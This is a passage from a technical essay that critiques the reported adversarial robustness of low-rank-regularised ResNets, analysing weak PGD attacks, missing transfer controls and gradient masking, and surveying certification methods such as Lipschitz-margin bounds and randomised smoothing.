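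An attacker can also try both methods on each image and keep whichever works. At 8/255, the white-box attack lowered accuracy by 16.9 points from the clean 95.4%, and the transfer attack lowered it by 38.6 points. Trying both would leave accuracy between 39.9%, if the two attacks broke entirely different images, and 56.8%, if the transfer attack broke every image that the white-box attack did. At 20/255, accuracy would be between 1.8% and 20.6%.

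The transfer figures also undermine two conclusions that Sanyal and colleagues draw from the white-box results: that a deeper network gains more from the regulariser, and that regularising features works much better than regularising weights. Under transfer attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the deeper 1-LR ResNet-50 did slightly worse than the 1-LR ResNet-18, scoring 56.8% against 60.8%. At 20/255, white-box PGD left the two networks with normalised weights at about 18% and the LR network at 76.6%, but the transfer attacks put the LR network's upper limit at 20.6%, almost the same as the other two.

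On CIFAR-100, the reversal appears for both ResNet-50 networks, but only with 20 steps at 16/255 and 20/255. ResNet-18 shows no reversal under PGD on either dataset. The white-box attack on ResNet-18 may still have been weak, because for the 2-LR network on CIFAR-10 at 20/255, it lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points more than transferred perturbations did.

### The control missing from the transfer test

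Sanyal and colleagues say they ran transfer attacks because the low-rank structure might mask gradients. They conclude that the regularised networks do much better than the standard ones in every setting, including under transfer attacks. These attacks were a sensible safeguard, but their results do not support that conclusion.

The comparison is flawed because the standard network was tested on perturbations computed from its own gradients, while the regularised network was tested on perturbations computed for a different network. Perturbations are usually less effective against a network other than the one they were computed for, even if the two differ only in their random starting weights. The regularised network could therefore score higher without being any more robust.

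A fair test needs a second standard network, trained separately and attacked with the same transferred perturbations. If the perturbations from the first standard ResNet-50 left the second with 55% accuracy at 8/255, the regularised network's 56.8% would not be evidence of robustness. If they left the second with only 20%, the regulariser would at least have made the network resistant to perturbations from standard networks. Neither the paper nor the account of these attacks in Sanyal's 2021 thesis includes this control.

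In the thesis's survey of defences, Sanyal notes that penalising gradients near the training images can make gradient-based attacks fail while the network remains vulnerable to other attacks. The LR regulariser does not penalise gradients directly, but its evaluation in the thesis relies on the same PGD and transfer figures as the paper.

### The smallest perturbation that works

Another experiment measured how large a perturbation had to be to make ResNet-18 misclassify more than 99% of a random sample of CIFAR-10 test images. Here the attack on each image stopped as soon as it succeeded. The table gives the average size of the perturbation relative to the size of the image, both measured in the ℓ2 norm:

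| Network | Attack | DeepFool | Least-likely class | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | White-box | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| 1-LR | White-box | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.060 |
| | Transfer | 0.047 | 0.18 | 0.056 |
| 2-LR | White-box | 0.18 | 0.098 | 0.076 |
| | Transfer | 0.055 | 0.20 | 0.075 |

White-box attacks on ResNet-18 eventually succeeded on more than 99% of the images, so there is no sign of images that withstand every perturbation. But DeepFool shows the same reversal as PGD did on ResNet-50. DeepFool is designed to find the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction, yet against the 1-LR network it needed a perturbation of 0.17 using that network's own gradients and only 0.047 using the standard network's. The white-box perturbation was 3.6 times as large as necessary. With PGD, the white-box and transfer attacks needed perturbations of almost the same size, so the target's own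 gradients gave the attacker no advantage.

The DeepFool result is more likely to come from a misleading local slope, like the bumps that Gomes found, than from saturation of the cross-entropy loss, because DeepFool normally uses the gradients of the class scores rather than those of the loss. ResNet-18 may therefore have a masking problem even though its PGD results look normal.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that fooling their networks takes 4 to 11 times as much noise as fooling the standard one. The factor of 11 comes from white-box DeepFool. The factor is about 3 if we compare the smallest successful perturbation for each network (0.047 and 0.055 for the regularised networks, 0.016 for the standard one). Even this comparison favours the regularised networks, because they were attacked with gradients from another network, while the standard network was attacked with its own.

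The appendix also lists the ℓ∞ radius used for each entry. For white-box PGD it is 0.01 for both the standard and the 1-LR network. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this is less than a third of 8/255, the radius at which the fixed 20-step attack left the 1-LR network with 31.3% accuracy. The 20-step attack would then have missed most of the adversarial examples. However, the appendix does not state the scale, and the reported numbers are inconsistent if it is 0 to 1. On that scale, a perturbation of radius 0.01 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.55, while a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 27.7. The relative size would be about 0.02 at most, well below the 0.060 in the table.

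### The weakness of the attack itself

Sanyal and colleagues' attack also failed on networks without any defence. After 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the standard ResNet-50 still had 31.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the standard ResNet-18 had 26.7%. Gomes attacked an undefended ResNet-18 on the same dataset at the same radius, and 25 steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. Gomes's accuracies are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test of only about 200 images, but that is enough to distinguish 0% from 27%.

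The white-box table therefore also overstates the robustness of the standard networks, and probably of every network in it. The comparison between networks is unreliable too, since one network may score higher than another only because the attack misses more of its adversarial examples.

The step size may be part of the problem. The appendix gives α = 1, following earlier work, but gives no units. The unit cannot be one colour level, because seven such steps would move a value by at most seven levels, which is within all four radii. The results for seven steps would then be identical at every radius, but the standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 43.1% at 8/255 to 28.9% at 20/255.

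If α = 1 instead means the full colour range, every step overshoots the permitted region and the attack moves each value back to the region's edge. With a radius of eight levels, a colour value of 120 could only become 112 or 128, never anything in between. Repeated steps would then add little to a single one. Gomes's results are consistent with this. A single step left the undefended ResNet-18 with 43.0% at 8/255 and 24.5% at 16/255, while the seven steps of Sanyal and colleagues left theirs with 40.9% and 26.7%. The networks and test samples differ, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

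The attack also started from the clean image. If the loss is flat there, PGD cannot move, but a random starting point inside the radius might lie on a slope. The attack ran for only 7 or 20 steps, whereas Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000, depending on how long their attacks took to converge.

Measured robustness also depends on how successful attacks are counted. Sanyal and colleagues attacked a 1-LR ResNet-18 and recorded two measures after each step. Instantaneous accuracy is the share of images whose current prediction matches the original one. Cumulative accuracy is the share whose prediction has matched the original at every step so far. Suppose an attack on three images takes three steps. The first image's prediction differs from the original only after the first step, the second's only after the third step, and the third's never does. After the third step, instantaneous accuracy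 is two thirds and cumulative accuracy is one third.

In the experiment, later attack steps reversed so many successes that instantaneous accuracy levelled off far above cumulative accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that attacks with a fixed number of steps are significantly weaker than attacks that stop at the first success. But the PGD algorithm in Sanyal's thesis returns the image from the last step, so the main robustness tables probably come from the weaker attack. Saving the first successful image would have taken almost no extra computation and might have lowered many of the reported accuracies.

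### How similar results held up under stronger attacks

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the usual check on reported robustness gains. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One uses the cross-entropy loss and the other a ratio of differences between class scores. If the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the correct class is first, the ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the ratio at 0.5, so enlarging the scores does not stop this attack from finding adversarial examples. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and needs only the network's scores.

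Gomes compared PGD with AutoAttack on networks trained in many different ways. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial training by Gowal and others | 88.0 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 61.5 |
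| CURE | 77.5 | 35.5 | 8.0 | 33.5 |
| Jacobian regularisation, strongest setting | 63.5 | 13.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Feature Scatter is a form of adversarial training that chooses perturbations by how far they move the network's features, and Adversarial Interpolation is a related method. Both lost little accuracy under PGD when the radius doubled, but about 30 points when AutoAttack replaced PGD. Gowal et al.'s adversarially trained network lost 28 points when the radius doubled, but only 3.5 when AutoAttack replaced PGD. The 1-LR ResNet-50 resembles the first two, since it lost only 1.5 points between 8/255 and 16/255.

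Feature Scatter also shows that a network can pass most of the checks and still be less robust than its accuracy under PGD suggests. Unlimited PGD reduced Feature Scatter's accuracy to zero. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, reduced it to 67.0%, almost the same as PGD's 67.5%. But AutoAttack found adversarial examples for more than a quarter of the test images that had withstood PGD. The absence of a reversal in ResNet-18's PGD results is therefore weak evidence of how much of its accuracy would survive AutoAttack.

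CURE and Jacobian regularisation are closer to the LR regulariser because they also add a penalty to the training loss. CURE penalises the curvature of the loss, and Jacobian regularisation penalises the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the image. The two networks trained with them kept most of their PGD robustness under AutoAttack, so penalties of this kind can produce real gains. However, unlike the LR regulariser, these penalties target the network's response to changes in the image, and both networks had much lower clean accuracy.

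A defence that separates the features of different classes illustrates how an attractive arrangement of features can mislead. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, gave each class a learned centre at several layers. Their loss for each training image is

distance to its own centre − average over the other classes of (distance from the image to that class's centre + distance between the two centres)

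Training pulls features towards the centre of their class and pushes the classes apart. The paper reports 46.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.1% on CIFAR-100 under PGD with a radius of 0.03, and states that its experiments show no obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues had found that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same radius.

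Mustafa and colleagues argue that a network is robust if the gap between classes is more than twice the furthest that an attack can move the features. Their loss widens the gap but does not limit the movement. If the gap is 5 and an attack can move the features by 3, the condition fails, because 5 is less than 6. Multiplying all the features and centres by ten makes the gap 50 and the movement 30, so the condition still fails by the same proportion. The loss nevertheless falls, because well-separated classes make it negative and the scaling makes it ten times more negative. Larger features can also produce larger class scores, which saturate the cross-entropy loss and make PGD less effective.

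The LR regulariser's length term blocks this route at the regularised layer, but its penalty also does not limit how far an attack can move the features.

Later research makes the original figure look even less plausible. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a RobustBench ranking from about 2024. The top network, trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, had a robust accuracy of 71.07% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 93.27%. Newer networks may have done better since. Taken at face value, the reported figures for the 1-LR ResNet-50 from years earlier beat that network on both measures, with 78.5% robust and 95.4% clean accuracy, without training on adversarial examples or extra data. The transfer attack alone rules this out, since it shows that the 1-LR network's robust accuracy is at most 56.8%.

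### Tests that would settle the question

The most useful test would be to run AutoAttack on the standard and regularised networks at 8/255. If the 1-LR ResNet-50's accuracy falls close to 0%, as it did for Gomes's undefended networks, the reported gain came from a weak attack. An accuracy of 10% would mean that the regulariser has a real but small effect, similar to that of the strongest setting of Jacobian regularisation, though more impressive if clean accuracy stayed above 95%.

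AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so a thorough evaluation would add an attack designed for this defence. RobustBench's maintainers also invite such results to complement their standard test. The attack could ignore the final layer and change the image until its feature vector matches that of an image from another class. It would not use the classification loss, so saturation of that loss could not stop it. It would also search inside the low-dimensional subspace, where the argument for low-rank features gives no reason to expect protection. Several random starting points would help it escape flat regions, and the evaluation should count an image as broken if any step from any start succeeds.

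Attacks that don't use the network's gradients would show whether masking is the cause of the reported gains. If SPSA, Square Attack or random sampling breaks images that a well-tuned PGD attack cannot, the gradients are misleading. Gomes proposes another test that takes little compute, the cosine similarity between the perturbations from a single-step attack and from ten steps of PGD. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. At 8/255 it averaged 0.72 for a network with PGD adversarial training, 0.48 for Feature Scatter and 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation. But it was only 0.06 for the undefended ResNet-18, even though PGD easily found adversarial examples for that network. A low value for a 1-LR network would therefore be weak evidence of masking unless it differed clearly from the value for a standard network with the same architecture.

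All these tests should cover several networks trained from different random seeds, including the second standard network that the transfer comparison lacks. The exceptional ResNet-50 result may reflect a single unusual training run. Sanyal and colleagues trained their networks on one graphics card, so five repetitions are practical. If only one of the five new networks keeps nearly 80% under the original attack, the result depended on chance. If all five do and AutoAttack then breaks them, the regulariser reliably masks gradients in this architecture.

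## What a certificate requires and what low rank adds to it

Stronger attacks can only lower the upper limit on the regularised networks' robustness, so a certificate is needed to establish a lower limit. A certificate requires a bound on how much the class scores can change when the image changes by a given amount, and low-rank features do not provide that bound. Low rank can enlarge a certificate only if the classifier still applies a projection onto the low-dimensional subspace at prediction time.

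### The Lipschitz-margin certificate

The simplest certificate compares how far an attack can move the features with how far they must move before the prediction changes. Let h be the part of the network that turns an image x into the feature vector before the final layer. Its Lipschitz constant L (a different quantity from the loss) is the smallest number for which

‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

holds for every image x and every perturbation δ, with all lengths in the ℓ2 norm.

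The final layer gives class c the score v_c · h(x) + b_c, where v_c is a vector of weights and b_c a bias. Let m_j be the lead of the correct class y over a rival class j. If a perturbation moves the features by d, this lead changes by (v_y − v_j) · d, which is at most ‖v_y − v_j‖ times ‖d‖. Since ‖d‖ is at most L‖δ‖, class j cannot overtake class y as long as L‖v_y − v_j‖‖δ‖ is smaller than m_j. Applying this to every rival gives

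certified radius = smallest value over j of m_j / (L‖v_y − v_j‖)

For example, suppose a network with L = 1 classifies an image as a cat. The cat score is 2 higher than the dog score, and the weight vectors for cat and dog differ by a vector of length 4. The cat score is 3 higher than the frog score, and those weight vectors differ by a vector of length 10. The two quotients are 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for frog, so the certified radius is 0.3. Frog determines the radius even though dog has the higher score. If L were 10, the radius would be 0.03.

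The formula for the certified radius does not include rank. The rotating feature map has rank 2 and L = K, so its certified radius shrinks in proportion to 1/K while both terms of the LR penalty stay at zero. The LR regulariser alone therefore does not provide a robustness certificate.

The regulariser's length term doesn't change this, because rescaling the features multiplies the leads and L by the same factor. But the term makes it easy to see how small L has to be. If features have length 1 and the final layer has no biases, the lead m_j is at most ‖v_y − v_j‖, so the certified radius is at most 1/L. A certificate at the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 would need L to be 2 or less.

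A valid certificate needs an upper bound on L, because an underestimate would make the radius too large. Sanyal's measurements of how far attacks moved the features give only a lower bound, since another perturbation might move them further. The standard upper bound multiplies the largest stretch of each layer and grows very quickly with depth. ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks, each of which adds the output of a branch to the output of a shortcut. If every branch and shortcut had a Lipschitz constant of 1, each block could still double a perturbation, and the bound for all eight would be 2⁸ = 256. With features of length 1 and no biases, the certified radius would be at most 1/256, too small to cover a change of one level in a single colour value. The true constant may be far lower, because it equals the product only if one perturbation receives the maximum stretch in every block.

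### A penalty derived from the bound

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, started from a bound of this kind and worked back to a penalty. They consider the adversarial distance of an image, which is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes a correct prediction. Extending a result by Hein and Andriushchenko, they prove that a perturbation that makes class k overtake class y has length at least

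m_k / ‖v_y − v_k‖ × 1 / (largest value of ‖J(z)‖ for z within R of x)

Here J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input at z, and ‖J(z)‖ is its largest singular value. The formula replaces the global constant L with the largest ‖J(z)‖ near the image, which can be much smaller.

The proof requires a continuously differentiable network, which a ReLU network is not at the points where a unit switches on or off. It also requires a linear final layer and a perturbation no longer than R, so the certified radius cannot exceed R. Suppose the first factor is 1 and the stretch is at most 2 everywhere within R = 0.1. The formula gives 0.5, but the certified radius is only 0.1. Extending it requires checking the stretch over a larger region.

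Searching a whole region around every training image would take too long, so Yang and colleagues simplified the bound in steps. They considered the derivatives only at the image itself, then replaced their norm with the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which is valid if no activation function has a slope above 1. Finally, they replaced the product with a sum, which gives the penalty

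(γ/2) × (σ²_max(W₁) + … + σ²_max(W_{D−1}))

for a network with D layers, where γ sets the penalty's strength. The sum leaves out the final layer because they wanted features that others could reuse with a new final layer.

The bound on adversarial distance leads to a penalty on the largest stretch, whereas the LR regulariser limits how many directions the features occupy. For example, a weight matrix with singular values 1, 1 and 1 has full rank but contributes only 1 to the penalty's sum, while a matrix with singular values 10, 0 and 0 has rank 1 but contributes 100.

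Yang and colleagues did not certify their networks either. They measured robustness with the Tangent Attack, which searches for the nearest misclassified point using only the network's predictions. It can overestimate the adversarial distance, but it does not depend on the network's gradients. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten random seeds, the penalty increased both accuracy and the measured distance. Most of the gain came from images that had been close to the decision boundary. The improvement was small for features learned without labels.

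The gain was clearest in ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. All reached about 96% accuracy, but their measured distances differed widely. The most robust networks had the penalty during pretraining and none during adaptation, when adding one typically reduced robustness. These results support the idea that limiting the stretch of the features helps, but they don't show how much of the gain is provable.

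### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of bounding L for a deep network by certifying a different classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the original network on many such noisy copies, and returns the most common prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the ℓ2 certificate that later work builds on:

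certified radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p_B is the probability for the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula follows from how much two overlapping noise distributions can differ. Moving the image by δ shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by δ. If the network assigns a class with probability p before the move, the probability afterwards is between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ), whatever function the network computes. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can at worst lower p_A from 0.9 to 0.75 and raise p_B from 0.1 to 0.25. At a length of 0.64, both limits reach 0.5, and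 the runner-up could tie with the top class.

The argument uses only these probabilities from the network, so smoothing works with any classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out. This includes LR-trained networks. However, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so it would not confirm the original network's accuracy against PGD.

One has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies. *Position* (2025) gives the usual procedure, which replaces p_A with a lower confidence limit and p_B with an upper one. This caps the radius even when the network gives every copy of an image the same label. In that case, if σ is 0.5 and the permitted risk of a wrong certificate is 0.1%, 1,000 copies give a lower limit on p_A of 0.9931 and a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 1.91.

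More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities but makes the image harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 27.7, the same as the length of a uniformly mid-grey image. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), smoothing often requires training the network on noisy images to produce useful certificates, and certification typically takes tens of thousands of passes through the network per image.

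### Adding noise only within a subspace

Low rank can help with this conflict between noise and accuracy. Awasthi and colleagues project each image onto r principal components and add noise only within that subspace. This shortens the noise by a factor of about √(n/r) but barely changes the image, so σ can be raised by the same factor without making the noise longer, relative to the image, than it was before projection. With n = 1,024 and r = 200 for each colour channel, the factor is 2.26. If p_A and p_B stayed the same, the certified radius would grow by the same factor.

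Awasthi and colleagues prove that adding noise only inside the subspace is equivalent to adding ordinary noise in all directions and then projecting the result. The projection is therefore a fixed first layer of the network, and the usual certificate formula applies to the network with that layer included.

The method was compared on CIFAR-10 with smoothed classifiers trained by Salman and others, using ResNet-32 for both. At a radius of 1.0, both methods could certify at least 35% of the test images, but clean accuracy was about 65% with the projection and about 50% without it. At very small radii, the network without the projection was better because the projection discards some information that helps to classify clean images.

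Awasthi and colleagues multiplied the factor of 2.26 by an adjustable number λ and found that λ = 0.5 worked best, although the theory allowed more noise. The noise in each retained direction was then only 1.13 times the baseline's σ, and its total length was half the baseline's. In their experiments, the projection therefore helped mainly by removing noise while keeping σ nearly the same, which made classification easier.

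Both methods also used adversarial training, with ten steps of PGD against an approximation of the smoothed classifier. The comparison therefore shows that a low-rank projection improves an already strong certified defence, but not that it can replace training on adversarial examples.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞ guarantees

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius. The general way to convert it into an ℓ∞ radius is to divide by √n, and theoretical results rule out a substantially better conversion for smoothing in the worst case. Awasthi and colleagues improve on it by using the projection. If Π is the projection, a perturbation z affects the classifier only through Πz. The relevant quantity is therefore the greatest length that Πz can have when no entry of z exceeds 1:

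‖Π‖∞→₂ = largest value of ‖Πz‖₂ for ‖z‖∞ ≤ 1

Dividing the ℓ2 radius by this number, called the ∞→2 norm, gives a valid ℓ∞ radius. For a projection of rank r in n dimensions, the norm is between √r and √n. With r = 200 and n = 1,024, it is between 14.1 and 32. A norm of 14.1 would make the ℓ∞ radius 2.26 times as large as the general conversion gives, while a norm of 32 would give no improvement.

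Low rank alone does not determine where in this range the norm falls. With four pixels, a rank-1 projection that keeps only the first pixel turns the perturbation (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 0, 0, 0), and the norm is 1, which is √r. A rank-1 projection that keeps only the direction in which all four pixels change equally leaves the same perturbation unchanged, and the norm is 2, which is √n. The norm is small only if every direction in the subspace is concentrated on few coordinates.

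Photographs are a bad case for this, at least in pixel coordinates. A subspace that reproduces them well must include something close to uniform brightening, and any subspace that contains that pattern exactly has the maximum norm. Awasthi and colleagues instead use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns, from uniform brightness to fine stripes. Each coordinate is the strength of one pattern, so uniform brightening changes only one coordinate. The transform is a rotation, so it leaves ℓ2 lengths unchanged.

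They combined ordinary and sparse principal components to find a suitable subspace. Computing the ∞→2 norm exactly is intractable in general, so they developed a fast algorithm for an upper bound. On CIFAR-10, the bound was about 17.4 for each colour channel, fairly close to the minimum of 14.1. For all three channels together it was 30.22, compared with √3,072 = 55.42 without a projection. The projection therefore increases the ℓ∞ radius obtained from an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 0.0090 to 0.0165.

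This guarantee limits the change to each DCT coefficient, not to each pixel. An attacker who brightens every pixel of one channel by eight levels stays within the usual pixel radius of 8/255, but changes one coefficient by 32 × 8/255, or about 1.0. That is 60 times the certified radius in the example. Awasthi and colleagues argue that protecting coefficients is reasonable because large changes to a few of them are visible even when the pixels change little. Their ℓ∞ figures are still not comparable with the standard ℓ∞ results for CIFAR-10.

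### Projections that remain at test time

Awasthi and colleagues' classifier still applies its projection at prediction time, which removes any perturbation perpendicular to the subspace, however large. A proof can therefore use the low rank. This isn't possible for Sanyal and colleagues' method, because it uses the low-rank branch only in training.

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, made the deleted perturbations part of the certificate. Their classifier computes an image's coordinates along p principal components, adds noise to these p numbers, reconstructs an image from them and passes it to a network. If smoothing certifies a radius R in the p coordinates, the prediction is safe against every perturbation δ with

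‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R

where the columns of U are the principal components. With two coordinates, of which the projection keeps the first, and R = 0.5, the perturbation (0.3, 10) is harmless despite its length. The perturbation (0.6, 0) lies outside the certified region, although it is much shorter. In general, the region is a cylinder that extends without limit in all the discarded directions.

They first checked whether attacks in those directions matter. They attacked a Wide ResNet trained with noise of σ = 0.15, using a version of PGD modified to change only the components with the lowest variance. On CIFAR-10, the attack could not change the 620 components that account for 99% of the variance. It fooled the network far more often than random noise of the same size, but it needed an ℓ∞ radius about four times as large as ordinary PGD's to succeed equally often.

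Some attacks do work through low-variance directions, and a projection provably stops them. But an attacker free to use all directions succeeded with a quarter of the radius, so the most efficient attacks relied at least partly on directions that a projection would keep.

Because the certified region is not a ball, Pfrommer and colleagues compared methods by volume, counting only points that are valid images. The table gives accuracy on clean images and the base-10 logarithm of the median certified volume:

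| | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, log volume | SVHN, accuracy | SVHN, log volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | −3,175 | 91.4% | −1,578 |
| Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | −4,377 | 92.6% | −4,280 |
| ANCER | 87.4% | −3,881 | 91.2% | −4,031 |

ANCER adapts the shape of the noise to each image. Pfrommer and colleagues compared against a version whose certificates overstate the guaranteed robustness, which makes it a harder baseline to beat.

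On CIFAR-10, projected smoothing certifies a volume 10¹²⁰² times as large as ordinary smoothing does. Because the space has 3,072 dimensions, widening a region by a factor of about 2.5 in every dimension would increase its volume by the same amount. The gain also comes almost entirely from the discarded directions. Pfrommer and colleagues report that the radii inside the retained subspace were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so an attacker who stays inside the subspace faces about the same guarantee. The largest ball that fits inside the cylinder still has radius R, so the projection brings little or no improvement here on the standard measure, certified accuracy at a given ℓ2 radius.

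### Projections and shaped noise since 2025

More recent work has continued to combine projections with certificates. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, studied a projection W followed by a linear classifier with weights u. If the correct class leads by m in a two-class problem, the exact certified radii are

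m / ‖Wᵀu‖₂ for ℓ2 attacks and m / ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks

These formulas are the Lipschitz-margin certificate for a network with no nonlinear layers. They also show why sparsity matters for ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose a projection of MNIST images keeps a single direction of length 1. If all 784 entries are equal in size, their absolute values add up to 28. If only 5% of the entries are non-zero and these are equal in size, the total is about 6.3. For the same lead, the sparse projection has an ℓ∞ radius about 4.5 times as large, although both projections have rank 1 and the same ℓ2 radius.

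Steunou and colleagues then compared ordinary and sparse principal components in front of a small nonlinear network, keeping 100 to 200 components. On MNIST, under a single-step attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse components and fell below 80% with ordinary ones. Sparse components also did better against PGD and, by a smaller margin, against Square Attack on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. These results are accuracies under attack, because the exact certificates do not apply to the nonlinear network. For future work, they suggest combining the projection with smoothing, which would certify the network.

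A projection either keeps a direction or deletes it. A less drastic option is to add more noise in some directions than in others. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives a general method for converting certificates for equal noise into certificates for unequal noise. For Gaussian noise, dividing each coordinate by its own noise level makes the noise equal. If σ is twice as large along one coordinate and the probabilities stay the same, the certified distance along that coordinate also doubles. A projection is the extreme case, with unlimited noise in the discarded directions. Matching the noise levels to the variance of the data could therefore exploit features that are only approximately low-rank, without discarding the small components altogether.

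Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, identified a mistake that is easy to make with low-rank data. One might discard noisy copies that fall too far from a subspace, instead of projecting them onto it, and apply the smoothing formula to the votes of the rest. Suppose this removes nine out of ten copies, and 90% of the remaining copies vote for one class and 10% for another. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives a radius of 0.64, but this certificate isn't valid. The proof applies only to probabilities among all copies, and the share that remains can change as the image changes.

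They show that counting the discarded copies in the total corrects the calculation without changing the classifier. The probabilities become 0.09 and 0.01, and the radius falls to 0.25. In some special cases, such as when the set of retained points is convex, the formula remains valid for the retained copies alone. It also remains valid for a fixed projection applied after the noise, because the projection does not depend on where the image is.

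### Certifying an LR-trained network

The easiest way to certify an LR-trained network is to smooth it as it is. The regulariser may help here, because smoothing turns accuracy under random noise into a guarantee, and the regularised networks did better than the standard ones under random noise. But with noise of about half the colour range on every pixel, even the regularised networks were close to guessing, so there would be almost nothing to certify at σ = 0.5. A test at σ = 0.12, which Awasthi and colleagues' baseline used for the smaller of its training radii, would be more informative. At that noise level, an image with p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1 has a certified radius of 0.15, and one with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 has a radius of 0.28.

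Training with noise and the LR regulariser together would probably allow a larger σ. A test of this needs to include a standard network trained with the same noise, since the noise alone may produce the same benefit. The method of Lin and colleagues might certify the original networks instead, because it does not need noise in training. It computes certificates in the low-dimensional space of class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they report stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation per image.

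Another route is to compute the principal components of the clean features after training and insert a fixed projection onto them at the regularised layer, before the final layer. If the clean features lie in this subspace, their scores stay the same, but the Lipschitz-margin certificate can improve. Suppose the clean feature vector is (1, 0), the subspace is the first axis, and v_y − v_j is (3, 4). Without biases, the lead is 3. The certified radius is 3/(5L) = 0.6/L without the projection and 3/(3L) = 1/L with it, because the second weight no longer has any effect. The projection would also remove the influence of weights left over from early training.

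The gain depends on having a useful bound on L, and the projection does not provide one. Adding the noise to the features instead of the image leads to the same problem. As Khilji and colleagues note for learned features, a guarantee for the input then requires a verified bound on how much those features can change when the input changes.

The earlier layer of the 2-LR network, with 16,384 entries and a target rank of 500, illustrates how the two factors compare. By Awasthi and colleagues' reasoning, a retained projection would allow √(16,384/500) ≈ 5.7 times as much noise. If the features and the noise both have length 1, σ is 0.0078 without the projection and 0.045 with it. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radii in feature space are 0.010 and 0.057. Six small residual blocks precede this layer. If their branches and shortcuts all had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the product bound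 on the stretch would be 2⁶ = 64, and the radii for the image would be 0.00016 and 0.0009. Low rank makes the certified radius 5.7 times as large, but both image radii are far below 0.5.

A network designed for a small Lipschitz constant would avoid this loss. Orthogonal layers, for instance, do not stretch perturbations. Pfrommer and colleagues describe earlier work by Zeng and others that applied smoothing after orthogonal layers that reduce the dimension. The certified radius for the image was the same as in the smaller space. Zeng and others used this design mainly to make smoothing faster, but it shows that smoothing in a learned low-dimensional space can yield a valid certificate. One could add the LR regulariser to such a network and measure whether certified accuracy rises.

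Sanyal and colleagues did none of this for their networks. Pfrommer and colleagues still classed the LR regulariser as a heuristic without a certificate in their 2023 review of defences based on dimension reduction. The later papers on projections and smoothing do not certify an LR-trained network. Someone may have certified one elsewhere, since smoothing needs only the trained network and standard code.
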